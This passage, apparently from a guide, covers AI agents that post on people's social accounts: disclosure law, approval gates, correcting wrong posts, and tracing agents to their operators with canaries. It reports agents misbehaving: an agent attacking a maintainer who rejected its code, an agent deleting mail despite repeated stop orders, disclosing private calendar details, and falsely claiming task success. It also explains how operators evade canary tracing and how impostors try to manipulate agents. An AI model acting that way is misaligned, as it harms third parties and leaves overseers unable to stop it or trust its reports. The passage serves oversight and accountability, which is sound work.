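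Some platforms also require a human to take responsibility for the account. GitHub, the code-hosting site where MJ Rathbun submitted its work, bans accounts that bots register but allows "machine accounts" for automated tasks. A human must set up the machine account, accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner is "ultimately responsible" for what it does. If an agent acts through an organisation's GitHub account, GitHub holds the organisation's owner responsible.

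X applies the same two words to anyone who connects an application to a personal account. Such clauses cover responsibility between the user and the platform, and what the user owes other people is a separate legal question. They also don't guarantee that readers can identify the person responsible, since GitHub doesn't require a real name for most free accounts.

### What the law requires

A California law passed in 2018 covers bots that communicate online with people in the state. It forbids using such a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

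The law applies to private people as well as companies, so in principle it covers a person selling a keyboard. But it defines a bot as an automated account on which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An agent that answers some of the messages on a seller's long-standing account probably falls outside this definition. Even if the definition did cover the agent, a seller like Robb, who never meant to mislead anybody, would lack the necessary intent. The law therefore fits dishonest accounts that bots run full time better than it fits personal accounts, where readers are most likely to be mistaken about who is writing.

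Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the company that provides an AI system and to whoever uses it. A provider whose system is meant to interact directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. For Muse, the provider would be Meta. A buyer in a Marketplace chat seems to be someone the agent interacts with directly, although a company might argue that its system is meant to interact only with the account holder.

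The Act calls the user of a system a *deployer*. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose that text is AI-generated if a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A charity that lets an agent post about a local election would have to disclose that the posts are AI-generated unless it met both conditions. A studio's post about its new glazes is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

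The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A private person whose hosted agent writes "I" on her behalf therefore appears to have no disclosure duty of her own under Article 50. This is less clear for someone who builds an agent with OpenClaw, because a person who develops a system and puts it into service under her own name can count as a provider under the Act.

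Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026, kept that date for the duties described here. The proposal gave extra time only for the machine-readable marking of generated content, and only to providers with systems already on the market. An organisation should check these dates against the amended text before relying on them.

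### An agent among friends

People may still treat an agent much like a person when they know it is software. In early 2026, Leonardo Borges, who works at a software company, built an OpenClaw agent called Liv and added it to group chats with his friends. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes two months of its use by about 15 to 20 people across nine WhatsApp and Signal groups. Twelve of them later filled in a questionnaire.

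Liv first wrote through Borges's own account, with a prefix to mark its messages. Three days later, Borges bought it a phone number so that it could write under its own identity. He then gave it a profile picture, because a blank circle looked awkward among contacts who all had photos.

None of the 12 respondents called Liv "just a tool" without qualification. One friend was hurt that it had not reacted to a photo of her baby, and another wrote after an outage to check that it was okay. Others tested it by asking for Borges's bank details or trying to commit him to expensive restaurant bills. The separate number made it clear who was writing, but some friends still expected good manners from the software and worried about its welfare.

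They also couldn't tell who had decided what Liv wrote. A message might follow a request Borges had just made, carry out a standing instruction from weeks earlier, or come from Liv without any instruction, and all three looked the same in the chat. When Liv arranged a lunch, the others did not know whether Borges had chosen the restaurant. Borges and Gill point out that this makes it convenient for an owner to say, "Oh, that was Liv, not me".

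They argue that the people affected should be able to see which of the three applied. A community proposal for Bluesky's network, *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, would partly meet this aim by attaching a public record to an agent's account. The record would name the agent's operator and model, and state how autonomous it is and what limits it has, such as "cannot DM". Readers would learn how the account usually works, but not whether a person had approved a particular message.

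Having its own account did not stop Liv from revealing private information either. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, it answered that the day looked open and the "only thing on the books is a family call at 11pm". Borges had not authorised it to share that. The friend who sent the baby photo had agreed to Liv's presence, but she did not know that the system could store her posts on a server Borges controlled. Borges and Gill therefore distinguish consent to an agent's presence from consent to its processing of messages. An "automated" label covers only the agent's presence, so an agent that stores people's messages needs a fuller notice.

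One group member pretended to be Borges and tried several tricks to authorise Liv to act for him. They failed because Liv checked the claimed identity against the message's metadata, the technical information about where it came from. According to Borges and Gill, without that check Liv, which had access to Borges's money and calendar, would have carried out the impostor's instructions, and the group would have seen only an ordinary message from a familiar contact.

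In *Agents of Chaos*, agents followed most of the requests of a woman who was not their owner. An operator shouldn't count on the model to notice an impostor. Ordinary code can check the sender's account or number before the agent accepts an approval, and a private channel between owner and agent is safer than a group chat. This check is easier to set up when the agent has its own account, because the owner's instructions then come from a different account.

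The study shows that these things can happen, but not how often. Borges built the agent, was the only person to code the messages, and sells a subscription product based on Liv. Most of the evidence comes from his friends, who had reason to be forgiving. A stranger trying to buy a keyboard would probably care less about an agent's feelings than about whether a person was available.

### What a label achieves

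Readers can learn from a label that software wrote a post and still act as they would have without it. The employee who followed the bad advice on Meta's internal forum knew that it came from a bot, according to Meta's statement in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. The footer on the post did not help the employee judge whether the advice was right, and it may not have made clear that the engineer who requested the analysis had never approved it. "AI draft, not yet checked by an engineer" would have been a more useful warning.

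In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh closed MJ Rathbun's pull request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the project had set that task aside for human newcomers, according to Mossdorf in *WTF*. Disclosure let him apply his project's rule, which is a good reason for platforms to require it. But it didn't help him after the agent attacked him, because no one was named as responsible for the account. Shambaugh described such agents as "untraceable".

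None of these cases compares the same message with and without a label, so they don't show how much labels change trust or blame in general. In the Liv study, Borges and Gill asked one respondent whether Borges or Liv deserved the credit for a good analysis, and the respondent said "Liv". If people blame an agent for bad work in the same way, a label could make its owner look less responsible than she is. Naming her beside the label should reduce that risk.

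Labels also depend on honest operators. A pseudonymous blogger, astral100, found Bluesky's label on about 59% of the agents they had tracked. In another post, astral100 reports that someone asked three undisclosed bots to add the label. One complied within hours, but the other two did not, including one that was posting about 142 replies a day. This is one person's informal count, but operators with the most to hide are probably less willing to label their bots. A reader shouldn't treat a missing label as evidence that a human is writing.

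An honest principal's choice of account depends mainly on whether she reads the posts before they go out. If the agent publishes text that nobody has checked, it should have its own account, labelled as automated and with her name on it, provided the platform allows one. If she reads and approves each post, she can reasonably use her own account, because she can take responsibility for the words whoever drafted them.

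The potter's kiln falls in between, since buyers will write to her personal account and the agent will send stock replies without her reading them. She can say in the listing, "An AI agent answers simple questions here. I confirm every price and pickup myself." Someone in Usman's position would then know not to set out until she had written. The notice has to be true, so she must also keep the approval gate on offers and pickups and make clear in the chat when she is the one confirming.

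## Reviewing posts, stopping the agent and correcting the record

The potter's listing promises buyers that she confirms every price and pickup herself. She could tell the agent to ask her first, or use software that holds each message until she answers. The agent may behave the same way under either arrangement for weeks, but an instruction to ask first can fail when the model loses or misreads it, as Summer Yue discovered in February 2026.

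### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an OpenClaw agent to sort a small test inbox. It worked well for weeks, so she let it look at her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Willison (2026), who reproduces her posts on his weblog.

A language model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation exceeds the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process. The agent continued from the summary and began clearing out her mail.

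Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes there.

PC Gamer quotes a reply on X claiming that the word "stop" on its own would have worked. If so, OpenClaw had a stop command, but Yue's longer messages didn't trigger it. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), version 2026.2.24, which came out soon afterwards, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt a run. The phrase still has to stand alone, so a panicked user who writes "stop" within a longer sentence may not halt the agent.

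Reports vary on how much email Yue lost. NDTV wrote that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, and *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a speaker at a technology congress in Barcelona said the same. TechBriefly (2026) gives a figure of more than 200 emails but doesn't explain where it comes from. The best evidence is the exchange Yue shared, in which the agent wrote that it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails" (quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*). Her screenshots also show a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, so the agent was not trying to empty the whole inbox. Archived mail still exists, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

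The cause is a little less certain than the amount. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but told another user on X that she might have missed something. When she asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. That reply seems to contradict her explanation, but it is poor evidence of what was in the model's context when it broke the rule, because her question had just restated the rule.

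The agent then saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show the plan and get approval before acting. This rule is only another instruction, and the model could lose it as it did the first.

### What an approval gate does

An approval gate is part of the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, so it still works if the model no longer has any record of it. It can work alongside fixed rules like Progent's. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out an order of checks in which the software asks a person only about actions that no "deny" rule has blocked and no "allow" rule has let through. For the kiln, a message containing the potter's street name would match a "deny" rule, the four stock replies would match an "allow" rule, and everything else would wait for her approval.

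The gate should publish exactly the text she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the software executes. Storing the approved text and sending that copy prevents this, because any later change by the agent needs a new approval. If she doesn't answer, the software should not send the message.

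Refusing one message doesn't stop the agent from trying another. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Similarly, if an account owner refuses "Come at nine", the agent might next propose "I'm around all evening". The owner needs a way to refuse the message's purpose as well as its wording, which in practice means ending the task.

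### Four ways to review posts

Reviewing every post lets a person catch any error before readers see it. It is also the slowest method, and in a chat it makes the other person wait.

Reviewing in batches reduces the interruptions. The potter might read seven drafts on Sunday evening and approve the week's posts together, which would also help her notice if three of them tell the same story. This works for scheduled posts but not for replies to buyers who want an answer now. The batch has to contain finished texts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details. A plan for "three posts about glazes", for example, does not show the price in the second one.

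With a delay, the software publishes after, say, ten minutes unless she cancels. Yan suggests a short countdown like this for reversible actions. It is a weak safeguard for posts because the software treats silence as consent. If she is asleep, the post still goes out without review, ten minutes later. A delay is more useful after she approves a post, when it gives her a moment to notice what she has just agreed to.

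The last method is to review only exceptions. The software publishes most posts and sends her the ones that meet some test. In a preview feature from Microsoft, an agent that operates a computer contacts a chosen person when it needs confirmation or more information. AuthorizationBench found fewer oversteps in runs where the agent consulted the user. But an agent has to notice a problem before it can ask about it, and *CURA* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. An agent in that study failed 71 of 361 computer tasks. It claimed success in 64 of those failures and never declared a failure.

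It is better for something outside the agent to choose which actions a person reviews. Ordinary code can hold any message that contains an amount of money, a time or an address, and any first message to a new person. A second model can also choose. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each of the day's 18 actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. That is a good result, but it comes from only one scripted day, and participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

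In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four other strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under strategies built around a plan, but the people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it was visible. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure, and a study of only 48 people could easily have missed modest differences. According to their comments, whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for a decision.

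This suggests that an account holder can get fewer bad drafts by agreeing on the subjects, prices and forbidden topics with the agent beforehand. She still needs to check the finished text, with the risky parts marked.

### What the reviewer has to see

Suppose a card on the potter's phone shows her the reply "Yes, that works!" for approval. The text is friendly and contains no private information. Approving it would be fine if the buyer had asked whether she could bring a van, but if he had asked whether she would take half the price and meet him tonight, she would be selling the kiln on those terms. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

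The approval card therefore has to show the message the agent is answering, preferably with the few before it, and the exact text of the post, including links and pictures. It also has to show which account will publish the post, because a marketing firm that runs pages for five restaurants can approve a good post and send it to the wrong page. The card should name the audience too, since "I'm away until Sunday" is harmless in a message to a friend but on a public page can let burglars know that a home is empty.

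Finally, the software should highlight any private facts and commitments, such as an address, price, date or promise. It will miss some, so reviewers still need to read each post.

Many existing prompts do worse than this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files, leaving the user without enough information to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that technical users can judge a request from the raw command, but other people typically can't. The equivalent for a social account is a card showing a function name and a thread number. Most people can only guess what approving it will do, and will probably press "Approve" if the last twenty requests went well.

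### Approving without reading

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency, after seeing too many requests, to approve them without examining them. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, call it a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some people turn the approval prompts off. In 80 of the 290 file reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. The researchers attribute this to fatigue, since the alternative was often to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

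Vendors' ways of reducing approval prompts have drawbacks. An "always allow" setting does so by letting the agent do more without the user checking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, finds that the only alternative to constant prompts in a commercial agent is often an automatic reviewer over which the user has little or no control. Programmers have a better option, the *sandbox*, which is a sealed-off area where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut prompts in its Claude Code product by 84%. A sandbox helps with drafting posts, but publishing a post means sending it outside the sandbox.

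People also miss errors when they do look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail. They often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. A false post is usually a silent defect, since no test fails when an agent writes that the studio opens at ten when it actually opens at noon.

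The same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they become "mindless" after seeing the AI do good work. Another said an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it". On a social account, a customer may have already read the mistake that makes a reviewer pay attention again.

In Yan's study, one of the seven actions that nobody had requested was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Seven of the 34 people who approved or refused every action let it through, as did 13 of the 44 who saw only what the model referred to them and 15 of the 31 who had set a standing rule to be asked. The last group is not strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" did not see the request.

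Fatigue doesn't explain all of these approvals. The day was short, and 30 of the 34 people who reviewed everything approved an unrequested call to the airport, probably because it seemed helpful. They were much warier of the public post, which had the lowest approval rate of the seven. It was also a simulation, so no one's home was really left empty. Even so, a fifth of the people who had to approve each action separately approved a post telling the public that they were away from home.

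### What review costs and what it catches

Suppose an agent writes 50 posts a week, 4% of them are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The agent then writes two wrong posts a week. The number that readers see is

$$50 \times 0.04 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.4$$

a week, or about 21 a year. At 45 seconds a post, review takes 37.5 minutes a week. All of these inputs are invented, but they make it possible to see what happens when attention falls.

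| Review | Wrong posts published per week | Per year | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 104 | 0 |
| 45 seconds a post, 80% caught | 0.4 | 21 | 37.5 |
| 45 seconds a post, half caught | 1 | 52 | 37.5 |
| 10 seconds a post, half caught | 1 | 52 | 8.3 |

A reviewer who spends the same time but catches only half the errors lets through two and a half times as many. That catch rate is plausible. Yan's participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, which made up more than a third of the actions in their simulated day. A person checking these posts would see only about one bad post for every 24 good ones, and could easily drift into approving everything. If the agent improved until only 1% of posts were wrong, she would see a bad one about once a fortnight and might well pay even less attention.

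Someone who switches from reading posts carefully to skimming them saves about 25 hours a year but publishes 31 more wrong posts, or one for roughly every 49 minutes saved. Saving that much time would justify an extra typo, but not an error like the keyboard sale.

A better way to save the time is to review fewer posts. If 30 of the 50 are stock replies that the software has already made safe, she has 20 to read, which takes 15 minutes. The two wrong posts are among those 20, so one in ten that she reads is wrong, and she has more reason to stay alert.

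She can also check whether she is still reviewing carefully. If she hasn't refused or changed a draft for a month, either the agent has become very good or she has stopped reading the drafts. Rereading ten posts the morning after she approves them, along with the conversations they belonged to, would help her find out which.

In an organisation, the reviewer must also be able to refuse a post. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only when the reviewer has the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully. A junior employee whose manager expects fifty approvals in a morning doesn't have the time and probably has little authority.

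### After a wrong post

When a wrong post appears, the priority is to prevent the next one. The Daily Star mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after he gave it access to iMessage. An agent working at that speed could do much more damage in the five minutes it takes to write an apology. But if someone is relying on the post at that moment, such as a buyer driving to the potter's house, the potter should ring him before doing anything else.

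1. Stop the agent with the product's own stop or pause control, or by ending its processes on the computer that runs it. Asking it to stop in the chat may not work. The time to find the control is before the agent first posts, and it should be reachable from a phone.

2. Revoke the credential on the social platform's own list of connected apps. If the agent signed in through a browser, change the password and sign out of all other sessions. A stopped agent that still holds a valid credential can post again as soon as something restarts it.

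3. Halt scheduled tasks separately. Willison noted in February 2026 that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, skips a task if the computer is asleep and then runs it when the computer wakes. Closing the laptop on such an agent only postpones the next post.

4. Keep the logs. Save the agent's history, its instructions and its permission settings, and take a screenshot of the post with its address, time and replies before editing or removing anything. This has to come before any reset, because resetting an agent can erase its conversations. What the logs can prove is a separate matter, but without them nobody can prove much.

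5. Correct the post where its readers will see the correction, and write it without the agent. Muse's apology to Robb's buyer added a second false statement to the first.

6. Tell the people affected directly, since they may never see a public correction. They need to know what the agent published, when, who could see it and what has been done about it.

7. Narrow the permissions before switching the agent back on. If it promised a pickup, take away its ability to send free replies unreviewed. A new line in its instructions is not enough.

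Rathbun's operator did almost none of this, and the agent ran for six more days. If a marketing firm runs the agent, its contract with the restaurant should name someone who can take the first four steps at any hour. Data & Society also recommends that organisations require access to records relevant to an incident. This access is much easier to obtain when signing the contract than during a dispute over who caused the incident.

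The right correction depends on what was wrong:

| Error | What to do with the post | What to tell people |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested publication | Remove it, unless people have already relied on it | That an agent posted it without approval |
| Disclosure | Remove it at once | Tell the person exposed, and don't repeat the fact in public |
| False statement | Leave it up with a correction attached, or replace it with one | What was false and what is true |
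| Unwanted commitment | Withdraw it in the same conversation | Whether the principal will honour it, and any offer to cover losses |
| Attack on a third party | Remove it and publish a retraction in its place | Apologise to the target without conditions |

Quietly deleting a false statement leaves readers who believed it misinformed. It can also make an honest mistake look like a cover-up if somebody has a screenshot. But if an attack stays online beside an apology, as MJ Rathbun's did, people can keep sharing the attack without the apology.

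### What deletion cannot undo

Deleting a post removes it from the account and tells the platform to stop showing it, but doesn't remove copies. The platform may already have sent the text to followers in notifications and emails, readers may have quoted it or taken screenshots, and search engines and archives may have stored the page. Other people's agents may have read the post and saved a note about it. The person who deletes the post usually has no list of these copies and no control over them.

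Even if every copy disappeared, anyone who had read a private fact would still know it. The best response depends on whether the account's owner can change the fact. If an agent publishes a password or an access token, she should replace it immediately, which makes the copies useless. She can change a phone number with some trouble. She can't do much about a home address, a medical diagnosis or the news that a friend is getting divorced, and in the last case the friend should decide what to do next.

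Deleting the post quickly is still worthwhile because it limits how many more people see it. But the principal should plan as though someone already has. If the post disclosed a home address, that might mean warning the rest of the household and meeting the next buyer in a public place.

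## Tracing a post to its agent and operator

Someone who finds a damaging post about herself may need to trace it, if only to prevent another. She has to find out whether software wrote it, whether a person told it to, and who runs the agent. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. Readers of Meta's internal forum could see that a bot had written the bad advice, but not whether the engineer using it had told it to post. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent, but outsiders didn't know who ran it or what that person had asked for.

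### Whether software wrote the post

The text of a post is rarely enough to identify the agent and operator behind it. One technique is *watermarking*, in which the vendor slightly biases the model's choice of words so that a detector can later find the pattern. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that paraphrasing the text with a second model destroys the usual kind of watermark. Even an intact watermark shows only which model produced the text, and a popular model has many account holders. Reply times and vocabulary can suggest that an agent is running an account, but not whose agent it is.

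Informal clues are even weaker evidence. Readers of The Shamblog tried to work out what MJ Rathbun was. One found that the account's profile photo shows Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans, and thought this might mean a human was behind the account. Another replied that it would be stranger for an OpenClaw bot not to have a crab or lobster reference in its name.

### Whether a person directed it

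*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no outside observer can settle this for a single post. The paper uses 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the first 12 days of Moltbook, the social site for agents that Luo told his agent to join. Owners there claim their agents through an X account, which gives the site a lead on who is behind each agent. That lead may be false, as it probably was for the "June Wu" dating profile. Even an owner's real name doesn't show what the owner told the agent to do.

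For each post $p$, the researchers define a hidden value $z_p$, which is 0 if the agent produced the post on its own and 1 if a person directed it. An observer sees only the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. Even if a post looks spontaneous, its operator could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that community's style, at about that time, and the result could have looked exactly the same. The observations fit both values of $z_p$, so they can't determine which is correct.

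In practice, operators direct their agents to varying degrees, from "be helpful" to dictating the exact text and when to post it. Zerhoudi and colleagues use the two extremes because an observer who can't tell those apart won't be able to classify the cases in between, such as Rathbun's operator writing "respond how you want".

The argument, presented as a conjecture, proves a little less than it first appears to. An instruction that could have produced a post may still be unlikely. Few people would dictate a routine comment on a stranger's glaze recipe at four in the morning, so an observer can reasonably guess that nobody did. Shambaugh's estimate of a 75% chance that MJ Rathbun acted without direction is a guess of this kind. But the post can't prove this, so a tool that claims to detect "autonomous" posts deserves suspicion. The argument also applies only to people who can't see the agent's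 configuration. A platform that published its agents' instructions could answer part of the question.

Very fast replies are an exception. If an agent posts about an unexpected event sooner than a person could have noticed it and sent an instruction, the agent more likely acted on its own. A slow reply doesn't show whether a person directed the agent, because an undirected agent may have been waiting for its next scheduled run.

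A fast reply rules out only an instruction given after the event that prompted it. Muse answered Usman's first message immediately, so Robb can't have typed the answer, but he had given Muse a standing permission that covered it. Similarly, an operator could tell an agent in January to attack anyone who rejects its code, and an attack in February would look spontaneous.

Researchers can learn more about large groups of accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues scored Moltbook's agents on five signals: reputation, a verified email address, a link to an owner, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the ratio of comments to posts. They compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The low scorers were much more likely to post once and stop (a ratio of 0.52 against 0.18), kept to fewer communities and varied their style less. The high scorers received 1.6 times as many upvotes, though this comparison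 is partly circular if upvotes feed into reputation, as they do on Reddit.

A platform could use such scores to decide which accounts to examine first. The researchers never knew which agents people were steering, so the scores don't measure human direction or show what share of posts people dictated. The data also cover only 12 days on one unusual site. Posts sometimes reveal who operates the agent. A simple pattern search flagged 26.8% of posts as disclosing private information, a category that included credentials, locations and operators' identities.

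### What 59 hours of activity show

After the attack on him, Shambaugh asked for help analysing MJ Rathbun's activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet showing how to extract the data from GitHub, and Shambaugh used the method to assemble a fuller record. According to The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The agent published the attack about eight hours into this period.

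The account's pattern of activity over two and a half days is good evidence that software was operating it. One person could hardly have kept up that rhythm, and it seems far-fetched that a team worked shifts to impersonate a bot. Shambaugh takes the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, which is fair if "autonomously" means that nobody was operating it by hand.

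The 59 hours of activity are much weaker evidence that nobody asked for the attack. An operator can send a message in seconds, and the agent's activity would look the same before and after it. The operator could also have given the instruction before the 59 hours began. Shambaugh leaves open whether someone told the agent to retaliate.

The hour of the attack doesn't help much either. Eight hours after a Tuesday evening is night or early morning, when an operator in the same time zone would probably have been asleep, but nobody knows where the operator lives. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it responded to other people, so he thinks the plot mainly reflected when Americans were online. The gap between his rejection of the code and the attack is more informative. If it was too short for a person to write the attack's 1,100 words, software wrote them, though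 someone may still have asked for them.

In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. It named that operator as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent's own GitHub account, so the comment did not help trace the operator.

Shambaugh had a better test for anyone who claimed to run the agent. They would send him a unique key in a message and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. A person could do this anonymously, and it would prove that they controlled the account when they posted the key, but not on the night of the attack.

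### Finding the operator's account with a canary

Most agents call a model hosted by a vendor. The vendor knows which customer account made each call, but not what the agent then does on a social network. The person under attack sees only the posts. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the posts to the calls with a *canary*, distinctive content placed where the agent will read it. When the agent passes that content to its model, a copy enters the vendor's logs.

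The person affected doesn't run the search. She reports the agent to an *authority*, such as a police force or a company that the vendor has registered for the purpose. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The authority judges from her report whether the operator is likely to be hiding, prepares one or more canaries, places them where the agent will read them, and notes the time.
2. It sends a request to each participating vendor, since it may not know whose model the agent uses.
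3. Each vendor searches only the sessions that were active around that time.
4. A vendor that finds a match either deals with the account itself, for example by warning the operator or suspending the agent, or gives the account details to the authority if the law warrants it.

If the agent answers messages, the authority can put the canary in a message. Otherwise the authority has to predict what the agent will read next. An agent that keeps attacking one person is easy to predict because it is likely to return to that person's page. In the matplotlib case, an authority might have used an invented reference number as the canary and put it in a comment on the rejected code.

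A *lexical canary* is a string, such as a reference number, that the vendor finds by searching for its exact characters. Any passage the agent has already read can also serve as one if it is long enough to be unique in the period searched. Someone who has written an unusual sentence to an agent may therefore have created a canary without knowing it, and should note when they sent it.

A *semantic canary* is a pattern of meaning or style, such as a habit of adding asides in brackets, that only a trained classifier can detect. It can survive rewording, so it can still work if the operator uses a second model to remove markers from incoming text before the vendor sees it.

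In simulated chats and forum threads, lexical canaries were detected nearly 100% of the time, with almost no false matches, when the agent passed the text on unchanged. In the main results, only about a fifth survived after a second model paraphrased the text, even though the researchers had told that model to preserve reference codes. An appendix gives a survival rate of around 60%, so the exact loss is unclear. Either way, lexical canaries work better for tracing careless operators than those determined to avoid being traced.

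Where an identifier is placed on a web page also affects whether it reaches the model, because software often cleans up the page first. Across seven methods of processing pages, a fake book number in the visible text survived 97.7% of the time on average, while an identifier in a hidden form field survived 45.1%.

Semantic canaries are too common to use singly, since plenty of people write asides in brackets. The authority instead takes $k$ canaries at random from a list of $n$, and the vendor reports a match if it finds at least $m$ of them. An operator who knows the whole list but not the selection might remove $r$ of the $n$ patterns from everything the agent reads. He escapes if he removes more than $k - m$ of the ones in use, and the chance of that is

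$$P(\text{evasion}) = \sum_{x=k-m+1}^{\min(k,r)} \frac{\binom{k}{x}\binom{n-k}{r-x}}{\binom{n}{r}}.$$

Here $x$ is the number of canaries in use that the operator happens to remove. With 50 patterns on the list, 25 in use and 18 needed for a match, an operator who removes eight patterns escapes detection only if all eight were in use. The chance of that is about 0.2% (Chocron and colleagues give 0.38%, apparently from an approximation). If he removes 20 patterns, his chance of escaping rises to about 93%. The vendor could then lower the threshold to five, so that removing 20 patterns would never be enough, but more innocent sessions would also match.

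The researchers expect heavy filtering to make an agent less useful to its operator because it removes material the agent needs. In their clearest evidence, a filter meant to strip out the canaries cut the success rate of agents solving hacking puzzles from 51% to 9%. An agent that writes insults probably needs less precise information than one that has to copy a file name exactly, so its operator might lose little by paraphrasing everything the agent reads.

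Limiting false matches in long forum threads means missing more of the marked ones. With 20 semantic canaries in a chat and a threshold of seven, the vendor found nearly every marked session, and over 97% after paraphrasing, with false matches in about 1% of unrelated sessions. Forum threads are longer and contain more accidental matches, so the vendor had to raise the threshold to about 13 to keep false matches to 1%. At that threshold, it found only 73% of the marked threads.

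If 100,000 sessions were active in the period searched, 1% would be 1,000 innocent sessions. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor rank the matches and send a short list to human reviewers, and they don't intend the protocol to trigger automatic penalties. Still, at that scale, a semantic match justifies further investigation but is a poor basis for naming anyone. A random string is far safer because an unrelated session will almost never contain it by chance.

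A correct match can also lead to the wrong person, because it shows only that an account's agent read the canary, and other people's agents can read the same public page. Shambaugh asked several AI chatbots to research his own case, and any that opened the matplotlib discussion would have read a canary placed there. Sending the canary in a private message to the suspect agent avoids most of this problem. The vendor can also check whether the matching session produced the offending post, since the log can record the model's output as well as its input. For a long post, searching the output for the post's words might make the canary unnecessary, but the experiments searched only what the models read.

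The search itself seems to take little computation. The work grows in proportion to the number of sessions in the chosen period, regardless of the archive's total size, and the vendor can divide it among many machines. Vendors already store text as tokens, the numbered fragments that models process, and searching tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. But the largest test covered only 13,000 sessions, which is few for a large vendor. Semantic canaries also require a classifier and a store of recent text or model data to run it on.

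### Where the canary fails

The protocol can't identify someone who runs a model on their own computer, because no vendor has a log to search. Shambaugh makes a similar point about openly available models, which are already widespread. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often rely on hosted models because those models are more capable. But a model that fits on a home computer can write a nasty blog post, which is much easier than breaking into a government network.

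An agent is harder to trace if its operator rotates among several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did. The authority has to ask every vendor, and it misses the calls sent to any that doesn't take part. Rotation may not hide the agent completely, because its software normally sends the earlier conversation with each new call, so the same canary could reach more than one vendor. The researchers didn't test this, and they leave linking a campaign across many accounts to later work.

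Tracing also depends on the vendor, which has to keep logs long enough, keep them linked to accounts, search them honestly and not warn the operator. A vendor may have good privacy reasons not to link logs to accounts, and OpenAI had no such link for the images its agents uploaded. A victim should report quickly because the logs may be temporary.

The same search could unmask someone who has done nothing wrong. A company might want the name of a person whose agent posts accurate complaints about it, or an abusive former partner might claim to be a victim. Each search also scans the sessions of many customers unconnected to the case. Chocron and colleagues would therefore limit requests to registered authorities, log each one, and have the vendor review it before disclosing a name. These safeguards are sensible, but an ordinary victim would have to persuade an authority to take up her case.

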